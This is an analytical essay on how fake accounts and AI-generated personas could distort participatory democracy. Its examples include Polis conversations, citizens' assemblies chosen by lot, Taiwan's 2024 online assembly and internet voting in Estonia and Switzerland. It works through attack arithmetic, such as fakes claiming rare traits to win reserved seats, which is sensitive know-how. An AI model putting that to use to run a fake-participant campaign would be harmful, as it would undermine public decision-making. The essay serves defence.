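The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, says little about bots in public. Its *Gaming Polis* says that many attacks would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data" and that gaming is not a concern for most organisations. The project does not describe the attacks, to avoid helping anyone carry them out, but offers to discuss botnet defences with large organisations. It also points out that a crowd of real people from one camp is not gaming the system.

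The claim is plausible for crude attacks. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, makes a similar point in an undated transcript on archive.tw, apparently about a vote on public projects. Tang says that detecting someone who uses three SIM cards to cast exactly the same votes in quick succession is a solvable problem. But an attacker could vary the timing and some of the votes, as long as the accounts stay similar enough to form a group. AI respondents with consistent personas, like Westwood's, may be well suited to this. Without a published test, outsiders cannot tell how many of these attacks the operators would notice.

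### Selection by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies avoid most of these problems because they choose the participants. A citizens' assembly is a panel of residents that hears evidence, discusses it and recommends a decision. France and Scotland have held national ones. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The organisers invite a random sample of the population. The people who accept form a pool and report characteristics such as age and gender. An algorithm then picks a panel that meets a quota for each characteristic.

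An attacker cannot get into a citizens' assembly's pool of volunteers by opening accounts, because the organisers decide where the invitations go. Suppose a town writes to 5,000 of its 50,000 addresses. An attacker with 1,000 new email accounts would receive no invitations, but one who controls the post at 20 addresses could expect two. If the attacker accepts both and 4% of the other recipients accept, the pool has about 200 genuine members and two fakes. The fakes would then hold an average of about half a seat on a panel of 50.

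Inviting residents by letter gives only limited protection. If 4% of invited residents accept, an attacker who receives a letter and always accepts is 25 times as likely to join the pool as an ordinary invited resident. Each letter must also contain a single-use code, because a recipient can post a general web link online and let anyone sign up without the organisers knowing.

Fake accounts can also influence an assembly without joining it. Organisers of Austria's 2022 national climate assembly ran five Polis conversations alongside it, with more than 5,000 participants in total, to provide input for its meetings. The Computational Democracy Project suggests also using Polis opinion groups to set selection criteria, so that an assembly reflects the range of views as well as ages. If the conversation were open to anyone and seats were allocated by group size, a fake group with 8% of the accounts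 would cause 8% of the seats to be reserved for people who hold its opinion.

### Quotas and open sign-up

If an assembly recruits through a public form, an attacker can add as many fake volunteers to the pool as the form allows, and quotas make the problem worse. Organisers need quotas because some groups volunteer much less often than others, so a plain lottery among volunteers would produce an unrepresentative panel. But when few people in a group volunteer, each has a high chance of a seat, and so does anyone who falsely claims to belong to the group.

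Suppose 400 people sign up for a panel of 50, and 20 of them are fake. In a plain lottery, the fakes would get 2.5 seats on average. Now suppose the organisers reserve ten seats for residents under 25, a group with only 20 real volunteers, and all 20 fakes claim to be 24. Half of the 40 candidates for those seats are fake, so the fakes get five seats on average. With s reserved seats, R real volunteers and F fakes, the average is

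s × F/(R + F).

If only ten real young people had volunteered, the 20 fakes would get 6.7 of the ten seats on average. In the town that sent letters, an attacker would need to control about 200 addresses to get 20 fakes into the pool, whereas with an open form it might take an afternoon.

### Selection methods that resist false claims

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which real volunteers lie about their characteristics to improve their chances of being selected. Many different panels can meet the same quotas, so the selection algorithm can use a lottery over possible panels that makes everyone's chances as equal as the quotas allow. Researchers disagree about how to measure that equality.

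One measure, Leximin, raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible. Baharav and Flanigan report that earlier work by Flanigan and others found a serious flaw in it. Leximin places no limit on the highest chances, so a volunteer can raise their chance to 100% by guessing which rare combination of characteristics the algorithm needs and claiming to have it. The opposite approach, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible. Nobody gains much by lying, but the algorithm often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

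Baharav and Flanigan's own measure, Goldilocks, penalises both extremes. The algorithm chooses the lottery that minimises

(highest chance/average chance) + γ × (average chance/lowest chance),

where γ sets how much weight the lowest chances get. With γ = 1, they proved that a coalition of c liars in a pool of n people can raise one member's chance by at most an amount of the order of √c/n, provided that every combination of characteristics in the pool has many members. If a tenth of the pool lies, quadrupling the size of the pool halves that limit. The proof assumes that the liars know the algorithm and everyone else's characteristics. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance at once. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) reports that a different approach, which makes the lottery as random as the quotas allow,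 also provides the best achievable resistance to false claims and avoids the many zero chances that Minimax produces.

These methods help much less against fakes. The proofs assume a fixed pool in which each member is a different invited person, who may lie but cannot add members. If 20 fakes and 20 real volunteers report the same characteristics, the algorithm cannot distinguish them. A fair lottery gives all 40 the same chance, so the fakes still take five of the ten seats on average. The organisers have to keep fakes out of the pool or check the winners before the first meeting. Checking the winners is manageable because there are only 50.

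### Taiwan's 2024 online assembly

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on 23 March 2024 about how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information and deepfakes. According to the ministry's report, organisers sent 200,000 text messages through the government's short number, 111, and received 1,760 valid responses. A computer had generated the mobile numbers at random, according to Liu (2024) in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The organisers then selected respondents to match the population by gender, age and place of residence, and 447 people took part in 44 groups.

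In a conversation on archive.tw (2025), Tang, who was digital minister at the time of the assembly, said that "the Beijing trolls cannot enter this protected conversation". Random texting does make a large attack hard. To receive 100 of the 200,000 messages, an attacker would need to control about 0.05% of all possible recipients, or 10,000 SIM cards in a country with 20 million numbers.

However, people who had not received the text message could also have filled in the sign-up form it linked to. On Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, a volunteer confirmed that the message was genuine and noted that the ministry's public event page led to the same form. The organisers also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals by sending the questionnaire link to companies and through online social networks.

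The published account of the recruitment does not mention comparing the sign-ups with the list of numbers. The checks it describes were for balance, such as whether the sample's mix of ages and regions differed significantly from the population's. Fakes could pass those checks by claiming the right age and region. Even a sample of genuine participants can match the population on three characteristics and differ on others. About 93% of those who took part needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with 54% of the workforce.

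Tang explained in a conversation on the Ministry of Digital Affairs website that telecoms companies make sure nobody else can imitate the short number, 111. Recipients can therefore trust that the government sent the message, but the number doesn't prove to the government who replied.

None of this is evidence that fakes took part. If 100 of the 1,760 responses had been fake and the organisers had selected them at the same rate as the others, about 25 of the 447 participants would have been fake. That would not have overturned the main results, because about 85% of participants said that large platforms should take primary responsibility for information integrity. Fakes could more easily have distorted the measured changes of opinion during the event. Support for using technology to detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 percentage points after the discussion. That is about 11 of the 436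 people who completed both surveys, so a dozen fakes who changed their answers on purpose could have created or hidden an increase of that size.

### Meeting in person or by video

Each person at an in-person meeting can fill only one place, so an attacker with 20 places has to find 20 people. Staff can check each arrival against the invitation, though an impostor may still attend instead of the person invited.

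Video meetings keep some of this protection. Tang describes rooms of ten people who can all see one another. The Taiwanese groups met during the same afternoon, so one person could not easily have taken part in two. Software from Stanford University researchers managed the speaking order, encouraged quiet participants to speak and produced a transcript, so a silent account would have attracted attention. A fake participant would therefore have had to talk for hours, which is much more work than filling in a survey.

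AI may reduce that work. The ministry's briefing for the assembly warned that generative software produces extremely realistic fake videos, including forged press conferences by celebrities. *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* (Vică, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues, without experimental evidence, that lifelike AI characters could fabricate "synthetic majorities" in virtual reality. Organisers of a video assembly have an advantage over those of an open virtual space, because they know how many people they invited and can phone them back. They could also ask participants to visit a local office once before the first session.

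The incentive to meet online is to save money. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether small online groups with an automated moderator can produce the same effects as face-to-face ones, since automated moderation would make much larger assemblies practical. The largest version of the idea is Deliberation Day, a 2004 proposal for the whole country to meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. If everyone can take part, a random draw no longer keeps fake participants out, so the organisers have to check each person.

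## What identity checks do, and where binding referendums differ

An organiser who opens a vote to everyone has to establish that each participant is eligible and has no other account in the system. With weak checks, opening a second account takes a little money or effort. Strong checks tie each account to something a person has only one of, such as an entry on a state register or a pair of irises. Stronger checks tend to reveal more about voters and exclude more of them.

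### Email addresses, phone numbers and account history

An email check stops little more than accidental double voting, because anyone can open another address for free. It excludes almost nobody, while revealing almost nothing about voters. Systems that identify users by cryptographic keys are no better protected, since *TwoStepDemocracy* notes that one person can generate many keys almost for free.

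A phone number costs a little, and many countries make shops record who buys a SIM card. The price of a fake account depends on how many accounts one number can verify. Maleki and colleagues study this kind of sharing. If a number costs $2 and verifies five accounts, an attacker who needs 41 fakes must buy nine numbers for $18. The organiser can insist on one account per number, but then a couple who share a phone get only one vote. Anyone who can obtain the phone company's records can also use the numbers to identify most voters.

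Organisers can also admit only accounts with a past, such as those that joined at least a year before the vote. An attacker then has to plan ahead or buy old accounts, which people do sell, as Litman found on Mechanical Turk. The organiser has to look through members' past activity, and genuine newcomers lose their vote. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that this harm to newcomers is hard to avoid. If people can drop a name and take a new one for free, a community has to distrust every newcomer. It can stop only if names are free but nobody can replace one.

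### Vouching by other members

In a vouching system, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person without another account. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines a working example. Duniter is software for cryptocurrencies that pay their members a basic income, so a second account would bring a second income. Members certify one another, and their certificates form a network of one-way links. Rules about the network's shape, together with time limits, restrict how fast anyone can add accounts.

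Douceur warned that fake accounts can vouch for more fakes, and limits on vouching only slow this down. Suppose a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, and each member may vouch for one person a week. Five colluding members can admit one fake a week, and every five fakes can then admit another each week. After 26 weeks, the group would have about 370 fakes.

Some methods, including SybilGuard and SybilRank, try to find such clusters from the network alone. They start from trusted members and follow links at random for a few steps. If the fakes have few links to genuine members, few of these walks reach them, so they earn little trust. The methods fail if an attacker persuades many genuine members to vouch for fakes. Schoenebeck and colleagues also showed that attacks at the edge of the network defeat methods of this type. Genuine people with few acquaintances are at the edge too,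 so a stricter rule would shut them out. Vouching needs no official documents, but it shows the organiser who knows whom.

### Registers and government identity

An organiser can match voters to a register by asking for details such as name, address and date of birth, and allowing one vote per entry. A second account fails because the register lists each person only once. But a match shows only that somebody knows the details. The marketing companies in the net neutrality campaign had the names and addresses of millions of real people, many of which would have matched. The organiser therefore needs a further step, such as posting a code to the registered address. Matching also shuts out people missing from the register and lets the organiser see exactly who took part.

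With a government electronic identity, the state checks a person once and issues a card or app containing a secret key, which the holder unlocks with a PIN. An attacker must corrupt the issuer, steal both the device and the PIN, or persuade the holder to cooperate. People without identity documents, and often those without a suitable phone or card reader, cannot take part.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) repeats two objections to identity checks from the SybilGuard paper: no single authority has the trust of every user worldwide, and requests for sensitive information scare users away. It proposes that each European Union member state issue anonymous tokens. The state knows who each person is, but websites receive only the tokens, and each person gets a limited number per site and period.

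For a vote, that limit must be one token per person, because each token would count as a ballot. An alternative called SyRA gives each person one pseudonym for each context. A second ballot in the same poll would carry the same pseudonym, but nobody could link a person's pseudonyms across polls. Both designs still require trust in the issuer. A state that secretly issued extra tokens could cast extra votes, and anonymity would make them harder to spot, so an outside auditor would have to compare the number of tokens with the number of eligible people.

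### Biometric proof of personhood

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to one real person who holds no other account in the system. The best-known biometric version is World (formerly Worldcoin), which photographs people's irises and rejects any new scan that matches an existing member's. Members later log in with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *BioBind* (2026) proposes a way to bind the duplicate check to that login.

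When a system compares each newcomer's iris scan with those of existing members, an attacker needs another person for each extra account. But the comparisons also reject some genuine people. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons, a newcomer to a system with 50,000 members has a 0.5% chance of being rejected as a duplicate. With a million members, the chance is almost 10%. People who live far from a scanner or refuse to use one also lose their vote. If a scan leaks, its owner cannot change their irises as they would a password. A town that used iris scans would still have to check who lives there.

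Physical gatherings can also stop one person from posing as several, without a scan. The projects PopCoin and Encointer give each attendee a token. If all the gatherings take place at the same hour, nobody can collect two tokens. This applies Douceur's condition of simultaneous testing to people. Such gatherings exclude anyone who cannot travel or has to work at that hour.

Montenegro's thesis, *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026), concludes that no existing method fully combines uniqueness, privacy, large scale and resistance to Sybil attacks, and recommends using a mixture of methods. Human Passport already combines account history, biometrics and vouching.

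### Real credentials for sale

None of these checks stops a real person from selling or lending a credential. If 41 members of a community sell their logins for $50 each, the buyer controls the decision for $2,050, and all the accounts still pass the checks. This is vote buying, not a Sybil attack, but it changes the result in the same way.

Montenegro suggests credentials that the holder cannot transfer to another wallet. These would prevent an open market in tokens, but a holder could still hand over an unlocked phone or vote as instructed while the buyer watches on a video call. Requiring a new face or iris scan with each ballot would make lending the phone harder, but the buyer could still watch by video. A polling booth protects better against vote buying because voters go in alone and can't easily prove how they voted.

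### Pew's test of three screens

Checks can also do damage, and the best measurements come from polling. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, surveyed 11,114 US adults online between 14 and 19 November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. The respondents came from an opt-in sample, whose members sign themselves up, usually for a small reward. Such samples attract "bogus respondents", who rush through as many surveys as they can without trying to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of removing them. The study did not establish how many accounts each person held, so its figures do not measure the share of fake voters.

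Pew screened survey respondents with four trap questions about things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. In all, 1,963 people (18%) failed at least one of the questions.

The commercial screen was CloudResearch's Sentry, which asks a few questions before a survey starts and inspects the respondent's device, location and browser. Sentry normally turns away people who fail, but Pew let everyone through to compare the results. Nearly half the sample, 5,369 people, failed, and most of those had given a poor written answer. Only 10% of those who failed had a duplicate internet address, the sign most directly related to double voting.

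To match respondents to voter files, Pew asked for their names and home addresses. Of the respondents, 49% agreed, and Pew found 73% of those in a commercial database of registered voters. These 3,977 people made up 36% of the sample.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said Yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
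| Gave a poor written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | almost unchanged |
| Average advantage of answers near the top of a list | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Matching made the sample worse because it mostly removed good respondents. Only 3% of people who refused to give their name and address said Yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching excluded everyone who refused, though they were the more careful group, along with people who were not registered to vote. It also missed many bogus respondents, since the share of yes-sayers was 12% both among everyone who gave their details and among those whose details matched. Mercer suggests that some bogus respondents supplied accurate details that may have belonged to somebody else.

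All three screens moved the presidential result further from the truth, since Trump won by about two points. Mercer thinks that many bogus respondents claim to have voted for the winner. Their answers had offset a bias towards Harris among the genuine respondents, and removing them exposed it. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, respondents with the same habit of saying Yes favoured the winner, Joe Biden, by 34 to 51 points. A sample can therefore give a nearly correct total because its errors cancel out, and an organiser who judges a screen only by the total may reject one that works.

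A binding referendum avoids this problem, because nobody leaves the electorate by declining to give a pollster an address.

### How Estonia ties a ballot to a person

Estonia has run legally binding internet voting since 2005, when 9,287 people used it in local elections. At the 2023 parliamentary election, voters cast 312,182 votes online, or 51.1% of the total, according to Envisioning's *Internet voting in national elections*. A referendum could use the same method.

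Estonia draws up its list of voters from its population register. To vote online, people on the list prove who they are with a state-recognised digital identity, which can be an ID card, a mobile phone identity or, since 2025, an app called Smart-ID. The e-Governance Academy says 54% of voters used Smart-ID in that year's elections. The voting program encrypts the ballot, and the voter signs the encrypted ballot with the same identity. The signature works like an outer envelope with the voter's name on it. Officials use the names to keep one ballot per person and separate the identities from the ballots before counting, as Estonian World's *The digital republic* describes.

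A voter can vote online again during the advance period, but each new online ballot replaces the previous one, and a paper ballot overrides an online one. An attacker who wanted 41 extra votes would need either 41 extra people on the list, each with a digital identity, or the credentials of 41 people already on it.

In *Estonia Parliamentary Elections, 5 March 2023*, observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, judged that officials had run internet voting professionally and transparently, with some technical difficulties. They also reported that some parties' unsubstantiated claims of fraud harmed public trust.

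### Switzerland's trials

Switzerland offers direct evidence about referendums because its voters decide national questions several times a year. Since 2004, 15 cantons have held more than 300 trials of internet voting, each for a limited part of the electorate, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*. Every participant is already on an electoral register, and the authorities post each of them the codes needed to cast a ballot. After the voter makes a choice, the website displays a check code. If the voter finds that it matches the one printed on paper, the system has recorded the choice correctly.

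Five cantons used the system on 29 November 2026. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that 16,740 people voted online in St Gallen. In Neuchâtel, which had stopped in 2019, 19,115 of 115,648 voters had registered for online voting and 9,755 used it. Graubünden plans to offer it in 48 of its 100 municipalities from February 2027, which would cover about 66% of its voters.

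In the most serious recent failure, 2,048 genuine votes went uncounted in Basel on 8 March 2026 because officials could not open the electronic ballot box. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked. The fault lay in Basel's access to the ballot box, not in the voting system, which Swiss Post supplies. The uncounted votes did not affect the federal result, but one affected voter asked what would have happened if Yes and No had been a thousand votes apart, a margin that 2,048 ballots could have reversed. Basel's e-voting trials remain suspended.

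### What a register does not prevent

A register may list people who have died or moved away, and an attacker could try to vote in their names. If 0.5% of a register of 100,000 people is out of date, an attacker could gain at most 500 extra votes this way. They would also have to find out which entries are wrong and obtain the codes or digital identity for each one. If a register leaves out an eligible voter, that person cannot vote.

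The best targets for someone stealing voting credentials are people who don't intend to vote. In Estonia, a voter who casts a paper ballot cancels any online vote a thief cast in their name, but someone who stays at home may never notice the theft. Low turnout therefore also helps this attacker, because it leaves more credentials unused. In Neuchâtel, 9,360 people who had registered for online voting did not use it.

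An infected phone or computer can change a genuine voter's choice without adding any votes, so Sybil defences don't help. A single piece of malicious software could reach thousands of devices. The check codes on Swiss voting papers address this risk because the infected device doesn't have the code the voter expects. But the check can be faulty. In 2019 researchers found a defect in this part of an earlier Swiss Post system, Swissinfo reported, and the cantons stopped using it. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) says that the latest test found no critical flaw in the current system but one high-risk issue. International IDEA's *Online voting current and future practices* argues that such procedures also need separate audits and certification.

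Online voters vote without the privacy of a booth, so a relative or employer can watch. Estonia lets voters replace an online ballot, so a voter can obey while the other person watches and vote again later, unless that person keeps the ID card. Swiss voters cannot replace an online ballot. According to electoralpractice.ch's *Opinion on the regulation of internet voting* (2025), ODIHR acknowledges that internet voting, like other ways of voting, cannot fully satisfy all the principles of a fair election at the same time.

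The register also does not protect against the authority that keeps it. A government that controls the register and the count could invent voters without opening any accounts. *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR* (2026) lists Russia, along with Estonia, Norway and Switzerland, among the countries that have allowed internet voting.

### The same referendum on platform accounts

About 42% of Neuchâtel's voters, roughly 48,600 people, took part on 29 November. Suppose a proposal there had lost by 51% to 49%, a margin of about 970 votes. If the canton had let anyone with a social media account vote, an attacker could have passed the proposal with slightly more than 970 fake accounts. The network of suspicious accounts that researchers found in Sweden was nearly nine times as large.

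When voters are checked against the electoral register, the attacker would instead need codes belonging to more than 970 people who were not going to vote, or a way to change existing ballots. Changing a ballot from one side to the other shifts the margin by two votes, so about 486 changes would be enough, or 5% of the 9,755 ballots cast online. The security of the voting software therefore matters more than fake accounts in a referendum of this kind.

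In a platform referendum, it would also be unclear how many of the voters lived in the canton. The organiser would need a supermajority rule as a second defence, and would have to guess the share of fake accounts to set the threshold. With a sound register, that share is small enough for a simple majority to work. Fake accounts can outvote the public in a referendum where an account is enough to vote, but none of the binding votes in Estonia or Switzerland worked that way. The nearest example is the Discord poll in Nepal, which chose a nominee whom the president was free to reject.

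### The EU wallet and electronic signatures in 2026

Government digital identity could let ordinary online polls use stronger checks. The European Union set 24 December 2026 as the deadline for every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds documents such as an identity card or driving licence and confirms details from state registers. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three countries had delivered one by September. In early December, a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission had still not finished the certification requirements.

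Use of the wallet will be optional, so a poll that accepted nothing else would shut out everyone who chose not to have one. Proof from the wallet that somebody is an adult citizen would not by itself stop repeat voting, because the same person could provide it twice. The poll would also need a one-time token or a pseudonym that stays the same throughout the vote.

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has its own plan for electronic identity. Voters approved it in September 2025 with 50.39% of the vote, and the government responded with changes to data protection, according to its *Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures* (2026). The launch has been delayed again, and Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) describes a proposal to introduce a reduced version first.

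Electronic signatures on petitions for a national vote are at a similar stage. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures put a constitutional amendment to a vote and 50,000 force a referendum on a new law. In 2024, journalists reported that commercial companies were suspected of forging paper signatures. The canton of St Gallen has since built a platform that prevents duplicates by comparing each electronic signature with the electoral register. Swissinfo's *First Swiss platform for digital signature collection presented* gave spring 2026 as the start of its pilot. At national level, Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament backs trials of e-signature collection* reported that both chambers supported a legal basis for trials but disagreed on details. The chambers later settled their differences and the bill was ready for its final vote, according to Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit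 für die Schlussabstimmung*.

Stricter checks on paper signatures have caused a dispute much like the one over voter-file matching. The government says the measures against forgery work, but a foundation for direct democracy objects that the new rules hurt the wrong people (Leuenberger, 2026, *Unterschriften-Bschiss*). *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»* (Bernet, 2026) cites an allegation that officials have struck out 10,000 signatures that would previously have counted. That is a fifth of what a campaign needs to force a referendum, although the signatures presumably belonged to several campaigns.

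### Before the vote

A referendum with a sound register can still follow petitions, consultations and polls that don't verify who takes part. Petition signatures can determine whether a question reaches the ballot, consultations influence its wording, and polls affect which side voters think is ahead. The UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership used the electoral register, but the petition for a second referendum did not.

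The damage fakes could do differs by stage. Fake signatures on a Swiss initiative could force a vote, but the registered electorate would still decide it. A European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's formal petition, needs a million valid signatures, and the Commission then decides what action, if any, to take. Fake comments in a consultation can mislead the officials who draft a proposal, and no later ballot restores a provision they dropped. The most exposed polls are those that anyone can sign up for, as Mercer and Westwood both argue.

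False signs of popularity could also change how real people vote, which no voter register prevents, and a small shift can decide a close referendum. A switch by fewer than one in a hundred yes voters would have been enough to defeat the Swiss electronic identity law. The narrow margin is not evidence of manipulation.

Governments could extend register checks to petitions and consultations, as St Gallen has done for signatures. This would reduce privacy, because a petition signature shows which side a person supports, whereas election officials can separate a name from a vote before they count it. Anonymous tokens like those proposed in *Clear Human Web* would allow one signature per person without a list of names, but they depend on government identity systems that most European countries have yet to finish.
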